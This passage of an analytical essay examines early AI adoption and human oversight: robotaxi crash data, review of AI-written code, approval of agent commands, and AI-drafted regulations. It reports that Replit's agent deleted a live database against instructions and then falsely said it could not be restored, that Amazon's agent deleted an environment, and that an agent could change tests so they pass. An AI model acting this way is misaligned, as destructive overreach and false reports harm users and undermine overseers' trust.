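The allowance for unreported crashes comes from Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. All three human figures are well outside the range for the robotaxis, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison may be unfair, because companies must report contacts so slight that a human driver would never mention them. In the five crashes from December and January, one robotaxi was standing still when it collided with a bus, three others were moving at 4 mph or less, and one drove into a fixed object at 17 mph. City streets also have more small collisions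 than the highways that lower the national average.

Other facts suggest that the software was worse than the raw number indicates. For most of this period, a monitor in the car could intervene, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. Slow crashes can also hurt people. Tesla first reported a July collision at 2 mph as property damage only, and later revised the report to add that someone had gone to hospital.

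The mileage is uncertain. Gioino gives about 700,000 miles by November 2025 and Jacobs gives 500,000. If the January total was too high by the same proportion, the rate was one crash per 41,000 miles. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders have to estimate the mileage to calculate a crash rate.

For a long time Tesla also kept descriptions of the crashes secret, calling them confidential business information. The descriptions it later released include two crashes in which a remote employee, acting as the human backup, was driving. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote driver took the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Remote drivers see the street through cameras and have to take over in situations that are difficult for the software.

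In September 2026 Tesla started a service with the Cybercab, a car designed for full autonomy. Cybercabs had eight crashes in two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of these happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, and both crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board. Without the mileage, the eight crashes are weak evidence of how safe the Cybercab is.

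Tesla's removal of the monitors was early adoption in the strict sense. The available record came from cars with monitors, and it was no better than that of human drivers. Tesla may have private data that justified the step, but it has not published enough for anyone else to judge.

### Waymo

Waymo took much longer to remove its drivers. Its engineers began testing at Google in 2009 with trained drivers behind the wheel. In 2017 they tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a suburb of Phoenix, and in 2020 the company opened driverless rides there to the public. It repeated the sequence in San Francisco, where it carried its own employees before paying passengers. At each stage, Waymo built up a driving record in one area before moving to a harder one.

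Waymo also publishes its mileage. Its researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, in a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent for Waymo, and crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent. Later company figures, which Gioino cites, cover 127 million miles and show 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

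Waymo's own staff did this analysis, and an average human driver is a modest standard because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. But injuries are harder to overlook than scraped bumpers, so differences in reporting matter less than in Tesla's case. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. The study was not fully independent, but it used a different kind of evidence and reached a similar result. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

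The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without a death.

A low injury rate can also hide a repeated mistake. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because they had driven into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. That autumn, schools in Austin found from cameras mounted on their buses that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo's own oversight had not fixed the problem.

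Waymo updated its software in November and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused and said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (Republic World, 2026).

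In one case a human check made things worse. On 12 January a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), also report that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, which makes Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers plausible. But a fault in Waymo's software or its instructions to assistants can affect every car in the fleet, unlike a single driver's mistake.

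On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. If that is accurate, the problem may now be fixed, but fixing it took months of driving on public roads after the first repair.

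A Waymo also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The company said the car had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is an advantage in braking, but the comparison starts with both cars travelling at 17 mph, and a careful person who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down. NHTSA is examining how the cars are supposed to behave near schools at busy times.

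Crash statistics also miss some kinds of harm. The senators who wrote to NHTSA about Tesla cite an April 2026 news report that five Waymos had blocked emergency workers during a shooting. They want companies to report such incidents and the miles their vehicles drive.

### The case for early deployment

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they cause 20% fewer deaths would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo can therefore present good evidence about injuries long before it can about deaths.

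Kalra then wrote *The Enemy of Good* (2017) with David Groves, also at RAND. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated 500 futures, varying how fast the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the long term in every future, because human drivers keep killing people while regulators wait and cars already on the road can improve through experience. In some futures, the difference was more than half a million American lives.

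A simplified calculation suggests that most of those lives are saved later, once the cars are mature and widely used. American roads kill about 40,000 people a year. If cars that are 10% safer cover 5% of all miles, they save 0.10 × 0.05 × 40,000 = 200 lives a year, or 2,000 over a decade. If mature cars that are 90% safer later cover half of all miles, they save 18,000 a year. Reaching that later stage six weeks sooner would save about as many lives as the first decade of early deployment, and a six-week delay would cancel out the lives saved in that decade.

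The argument therefore depends mostly on whether early deployment speeds up the arrival of much safer cars. Experience on public roads reveals problems that engineers missed, such as the cars' handling of school buses. But companies can gain much of that experience with trained drivers on board, as Waymo did for years, and the repeated violations in Austin show that companies do not always fix a problem quickly once they find it.

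Crashes can also slow progress. Uber stopped testing for nine months after Herzberg's death, then resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors ended the robotaxi project a year later. Waymo kept expanding, which suggests that a bad crash hurts the company responsible much more than the whole industry. That supports Kalra and Groves, but a series of deaths involving several companies' cars might provoke a broader reaction.

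Their argument also assumes that a regulator can tell when cars are 10% safer. By the method in *Driving to Safety*, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving, and even a 10% reduction in injuries would take about 700 million. In practice, a regulator applying the permissive policy would be relying on an estimate, which could easily be no more than the maker's belief that its cars are slightly safer. If the cars in the example turned out to be 10% more dangerous, they would cause 2,000 additional deaths in the first decade instead of preventing that many.

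The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. Passengers choose to take the risk of riding in a robotaxi, but pedestrians have no say in whether they share the road with one. If early robotaxis killed fewer people overall but more pedestrians, the total would hide an increased risk to pedestrians that many people would consider unfair. Waymo's results so far suggest that this isn't happening, because its cars also injure pedestrians less often.

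Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near-perfection from a car with Waymo's record. They give much less support to removing the monitors from Tesla's robotaxis, because even their permissive policy requires cars to be safer than human drivers, and Tesla had published no evidence that its cars were.

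## Code written by AI

Programming should be one of the safer fields in which to adopt AI early, because programmers can run an ordinary program thousands of times before a customer sees it and can usually undo a change that goes wrong. Carmakers, by contrast, need millions of miles of driving to learn how often their software injures people. Programming is also a good field for studying human review, because programmers' tools record who wrote and approved each change.

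### How a change reaches users

A developer works on a separate copy of the project and saves the work in small bundles called commits. Automated tests run the new code and compare the results with the expected ones. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Another developer normally reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. Someone merges the change, and the team eventually packages merged changes into a release for customers.

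Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much AI increases the output of each step. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many of them use AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

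| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The growth in lines of code exaggerates the benefit, since AI may write 50 lines where a person would write 20. The growth in releases may understate it, because one release can contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers were launching more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

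Their explanation is that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one is useless without more of the other. Suppose code A and human effort H start at 1 and count equally. Output at that step is then

Q = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. Tripling the code and increasing human effort by 50% raises output by 82%. A company that wants much more finished software therefore has to find more reviewers, make reviewing faster or review each change less.

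### Orders to use AI

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees in 2025 that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the large gains that industry leaders promise with the smaller gains researchers have measured. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but a study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them 19% slower.

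Some of the most impressive figures come from the AI labs that sell coding tools. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Such figures put pressure on managers at other firms, who may fear falling behind. But this figure comes from a company that sells the model, and it doesn't measure how many faults the code contained.

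Anthropic also argues that customers could delegate more than they do, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang", according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. It cites an estimate that one of its models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That rate is useful if someone can recognise the failures with little effort, so the argument depends on how well people review the work.

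### A company that doubled its output

He and his colleagues had access to the records of a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave several hundred engineers twelve months to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

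Not all of this increase came from AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some stricter statistical methods gave smaller effects. Developers did not seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

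Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Setting the earlier number of pull requests at 100 gives approximate totals:

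| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Many of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment, and the records don't show whether those reviewers read the changes carefully or just clicked "approve".

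He and colleagues found that people at the company were about as likely to review pull requests labelled as AI's work as others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. AI's changes drew about 9% more comments after the order and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The company kept pace with the surge by letting more changes skip human review, and the review that remained was still slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging or closing. In 2026 the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours.

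### What flat merge and revert rates show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because it would be 100% if reviewers approved everything.

Reverts, in which developers undo a change they have already merged, are more informative. The share of pull requests that were reverted declined slightly, when it should have risen if AI had been constantly breaking the product. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI's changes, but they opened more new features by about the same amount. This suggests that they were busier in general, rather than spending more of their effort on repairs.

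This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality did not decline, because a revert requires someone to notice a fault soon enough and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. Fewer people were reading the code, so some faults may have gone unnoticed for longer. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. With 3.1 times as many changes, even a steady rate means about three times as many broken changes.

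### Evidence from other projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

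Among developers who run fleets of agents, human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so roughly half of the decline came from changes in which projects were active. By the end of the period, AI use was identifiable in only 17% of pull requests in the paper's data. If developers used AI in other pull requests without leaving a trace, the comparison group includes some AI-assisted work.

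Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how carefully people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests made jointly by people and AI without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors with little ownership of a project got these changes approved with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did. Projects merged all five agents' work faster on average than people's, but that alone does not prove careless review, since people may have given the agents narrower tasks.

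The most alarming numbers come from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring software teams. *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and reports a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review as teams moved from low to high AI use. This is weaker evidence than the study by He and colleagues. Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, without a control group, so other changes over the same two years could explain the difference. It also published only statistically significant correlations, which favours dramatic findings.

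A 31.3% increase in changes merged without review is hard to interpret without a starting point. If the share had been 10%, it would now be about 13%. Faros AI also reports 58% more incidents a month and 16% more merged pull requests per developer. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%, but the report puts the increase at 243%. The figures may come from different teams, but then a reader can't combine them into one account of what happened.

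### Choosing what people read

A project can protect code review by accepting less code. In PyTorch's *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026), a maintainer of the machine-learning library reports that regular and new contributors are both submitting more, but merges have not kept pace. The maintainer suspects that many submissions are poor and that reviewers were already at their limit. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a stricter approach at the Pi project, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust. This saves reviewers time but may turn away good work by strangers.

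A company that has ordered its staff to produce more cannot easily do the same, but it can choose which changes people read. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes affect payments and logins, and 10% of those contain a serious fault, compared with 1% of the other 900. Reviewers have time to read 300 changes and catch half the faults they encounter. They will catch about three of the 19 faults if they read 300 changes at random, but six if they read all 100 risky changes and 200 of the others. Faros AI recommends a similar division, with people reading security-sensitive code and AI reviewing the less risky parts.

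The method fails if the sorting is wrong. For example, a change to a harmless-looking settings file can disable a login check. A firm also needs to read a small random sample of the supposedly safe changes to estimate how many faults they contain.

### AI that reviews AI

Anthropic built its own AI reviewer after its engineers' code output grew by 200% in a year. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% before the tool to 54% now. A person still has to approve each change. The tool is one of several on sale. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, 28% of respondents used AI for code review, up from 17% a year earlier.

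In Anthropic's results, reported by InfoQ (2026), the tool found something to comment on in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong.

That last figure measures false alarms, not missed faults. If a set of changes contains 100 faults and the review tool reports 50 of them and nothing else, it raises no false alarms but misses half the faults. Engineers may also accept a wrong finding without checking it, especially if their coding agent can make the suggested change in seconds. To measure how many faults the tool misses, someone would have to plant known faults or track approved changes long enough to see what breaks.

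Two AI systems may also miss the same faults. Suppose an AI that writes code puts a serious fault into 5% of changes, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of changes get through with a fault. If the reviewer is the same model as the writer and misses 80% of its faults, 4% of changes get through with one. Using a different model as the reviewer might help, as might giving the reviewer the customer's original request instead of the writer's summary of it.

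Ronacher expects machines to review machine-written code, so that people see only code that has passed the toughest automated check available. But he thinks that as long as machines cannot be accountable, people must be able to understand the result. Human reviewers would then be left mainly with the hard cases, like Bainbridge's operators.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also run commands on a developer's computer, some of which can delete files or publish passwords. Asking the user to approve each command is a form of human oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work, so they evidently exercise judgement when the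 decision is more substantial.

Many users turn off the agent's requests for approval. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users may have learned when to trust the agent, or they may have grown tired of clicking. Anthropic found that its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a trend across all users partly reflects newcomers with different projects.

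To test how well people check commands, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. An automated check, itself an AI system, judged the same commands. The reported totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
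|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline much like that of the watchers in Mackworth's clock test. The testers would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, raising the combined total from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. The testers were therefore a poor backup, because they tended to miss the same commands as the check.

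Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It says business customers who adopted the automatic mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than someone connected to their employer's database. The post also does not report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even allowing for these objections, the gap is too large for the approval button to count as a serious safeguard.

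Data from real use shows the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This data is less reliable because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic mode the default for most subscribers, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

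### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing what they want. On the ninth day, he wrote in a series of public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told it, in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission.

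Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation. The agent had access to the live database, and nothing in the software blocked it from deleting the records. There was no separate copy of the data on which a mistake would have been harmless. There was also no pull request for a second person to read, so Lemkin could object only after the deletion.

The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. He had earlier complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and misreported a test. Asking an agent what it has done means relying on the system that just failed, so the useful evidence is in backups and logs that the agent cannot alter.

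Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and was adding a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Professional teams had kept test data apart from live data for decades. Before Replit made this separation automatic, it had sold its agent to people who might not know they needed it.

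### Amazon's outages

Amazon and its critics disagree about whether AI was to blame for a service interruption in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and affected a service customers use to track their cloud spending. According to the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make a change, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The newspaper also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

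Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company added that the interruption affected one service in one region, and that the company had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the permissions were a human mistake and the agent chose a destructive way to complete its task. Broad permissions may be tolerable for an experienced engineer whose habits colleagues know, but they may be riskier for an agent that can act within seconds and whose rate of destructive choices nobody has measured. Calling the result user error puts the engineer in Elish's moral crumple zone, although a company that orders wide use of agents also decides what they may access. Amazon's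 own remedy was to add a second person at a step that had not required one.

In March the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail division had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and that a briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that one, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. As in the strike on the school in Minab, a tool passed on an old record and the person using it did not check whether it was still true.

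### The Bun port

The port of Bun to a new programming language in July 2026 shows how much automated checks can do when people have built them beforehand. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its developers used AI to move its code from Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so it had an interest in the port succeeding.

No team could carefully read a rewrite of a large program in a short time. But in a port, the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun also had an extensive test suite, which did much of the checking. If the new version fails a test that the old one passed, the developers know that something has changed and roughly where to look. An agent can repeatedly run the tests and repair the code before a person reads anything.

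These conditions are uncommon. Most new features have no earlier version to imitate, so somebody has to decide what correct behaviour is. A port can pass every test and still differ in ways that matter to users, because they rely on behaviour nobody thought to test. The tests also don't measure whether the maintainers understand the new code well enough to repair it in an emergency.

### Why code is easier to check, and where that fails

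A computer can often run 30,000 tests in an afternoon, while a car would take years to encounter 30,000 emergencies. If no test fails, the rule of three suggests an error rate below 0.01%. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) therefore wants developers to attach evidence, such as test results, to each pull request and to use human review mainly for risk and intent.

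Developers can also limit the damage from faults that tests miss. They can release a new version to 1% of users first, watch for errors and restore the old version if any appear. Restoring the old version fixes a broken button or a slow page, but it does not reverse a password leak or a payment to the wrong account. Developers can recover deleted data only if they have a backup that the same mistake did not destroy.

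Security is a harder problem because the rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker looks for inputs nobody tested. A login page might handle 30,000 ordinary passwords correctly and still admit anyone who types one particular string of characters. Its measured error rate would be zero until someone found the string, after which every attempt could succeed.

A model that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes for its own code. Suppose a shop offers 10% off orders over £100. If the model reads "over" as "at least", it will write code that charges £90 for an order of exactly £100, and it may write a test that expects £90. The test will pass, and an AI reviewer that reads the rule the same way will approve the code. A person who knows the shop's rule could catch the mistake by reading the test, without reading the code. People can therefore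 check more by writing or reading tests than by skimming thousands of lines of code, as long as they also stop the agent from changing a test to make it pass.

Poor design may not cause any test to fail. A program can store customers' addresses in five places and work well until someone changes the format in only four of them. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their merge, revert and bug-fix figures would not reflect this kind of damage. It may take years to appear, and by then the company may employ no one who has read the code.

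## Laws and regulations drafted with AI

Since 2023, governments in Brazil, the United States and the United Arab Emirates have used AI to draft or revise legal texts, or announced that they would. Governments cannot test a regulation automatically, as programmers test code, so they rely on people to read the text carefully and on those affected by it to object.

The US Department of Transportation has one of the most ambitious plans for drafting regulations with AI. Its agencies include the FAA, which certified the 737 MAX, and NHTSA, which regulates the safety of Tesla's and Waymo's cars.

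### The path of a federal regulation

Congress often passes a law that sets a goal and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency's lawyers, engineers and economists prepare a draft. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. It must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule, which OIRA may review again. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

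The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule about how the department makes rules, took just over a year to go through this process. The department proposed it on 16 May 2025, accepted comments for a month and received 18. It published the final rule on 27 April 2026, and the rule took effect a month later. Commenters improved the rule; one, for example, persuaded the department to publish any complaints it relies on as evidence for a new rule.

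Each reviewer looks for different problems. OIRA mainly looks at costs, benefits and the president's priorities, and commenters focus on whatever affects them. A court asks whether the agency had the authority to act, followed the required procedure and gave good reasons. The agency's own staff are usually the only people whose job is to make sure every line is correct.

Courts sometimes catch serious omissions. In 1981 the Transportation Department withdrew a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the withdrawal was arbitrary, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

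### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the department planned to write regulations with its version of Gemini, Google's large language model. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the previous month. The presenter asked for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that would become law.

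According to one attendee, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. But writing is only part of making a rule. Suppose staff spend 200 hours writing a rule and 800 hours on research, economic analysis and legal checks. If AI did 90% of the writing, it would save 180 of the 1,000 hours, or 18%. To save 80%, the department would also need AI to do most of the other work.

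Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. He said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

Zerzan's remarks suggest that much of the pressure came from above. He said President Trump was "very excited" about the initiative and called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government. In an April 2025 memo, the White House had already encouraged agencies to expand their use of AI, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one told ProPublica that the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

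Staff would provide the human check by correcting Gemini's drafts. Three people at the demonstration said the presenter did not seem very concerned about invented or false statements, and one employee concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Some employees thought this was irresponsible, because a mistake in a transport rule can lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having a high-school intern write the rules. He had left the previous August, before the plan began.

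An agency uses the preamble, the text that introduces a regulation, to explain its reasons and answer its critics. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of this text as "word salad", and much of it is repetitive, but a court will read it when deciding whether the agency acted reasonably. A fluent preamble that misdescribes the evidence could make the agency lose its case.

### After January 2026

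By January the department had used AI to draft an FAA rule, according to an employee who had been briefed on it. ProPublica did not name the rule, which was still unpublished. Agencies do not have to state in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, that AI drafted a rule, so readers could not easily recognise this one even if it has since been published. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its quality with that of other rules.

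The department has since adopted some safeguards for its use of AI. Its AI policy, issued in July, bases the required oversight on how often and how persistently people use a system, and with what impact (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). A nationwide safety rule should rank high on impact. The policy also commits the department to keeping AI records under the government's retention schedules, which could help a court later find out what staff had asked a model to do.

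The April procedures require the department to give the public an extra opportunity to comment on any rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. Zerzan's 30-day target could still be met, because it covers only the time before a draft reaches OIRA, but faster drafting would shorten only part of the process for these rules.

The department has also begun using AI agents to sort comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg article summarised in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). If AI both writes a proposal and summarises the objections to it, staff could miss a problem in the draft and miss it again in the comments.

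### Deleting regulations with AI

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, wanted to use AI mainly to remove regulations. A leaked presentation from 2025 proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the documents for lawyers to edit. DOGE promoted the idea at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), among other places.

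FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* uses documents released under freedom-of-information law to describe the tool, SweetREX. The software would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to record their reasons in a spreadsheet, so a reviewer short of time could let a deletion through by doing nothing.

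The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool had already produced decisions on more than 1,000 sections of HUD's regulations. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places and wrongly concluded that regulations went beyond it. In this case, someone with the necessary expertise noticed the errors. A source familiar with the later document release told FedScoop that the documents did not show whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules on the tool's advice.

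DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. In a presentation, it estimated that people took about 36 hours to analyse and review more than 100,000 public comments, and that the tool would take 2.4 hours. If one person did the work, 36 hours would allow at most about 1.3 seconds per comment. The 36-hour figure is doubtful even if many comments were identical form letters, and a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect". The claimed saving is therefore weak evidence of how much time the tool would save.

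### Porto Alegre and the United Arab Emirates

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text without changing it or telling his colleagues where it came from. All 36 councillors approved it. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance took effect in November, because he thought the council would otherwise have refused to vote on it.

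The unanimous vote shows that an elected council can pass a text written by AI without anyone knowing that it might need a different kind of check. It does not show that the councillors missed an error, since the ordinance was short and they may simply have agreed with it. The council's president first called the episode a dangerous precedent, but later said it was going to be a trend.

The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger project in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write laws, connect them with court rulings and public services, track their effects, and suggest changes. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, predicted that the system would make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

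The United Arab Emirates could benefit from a system that detects when a new law contradicts an old one. But fewer outsiders could stop a mistake, because the Federal National Council can advise on bills but not block them. Faster drafting would therefore give the officials who work with the system more responsibility for catching mistakes.

### Invented references

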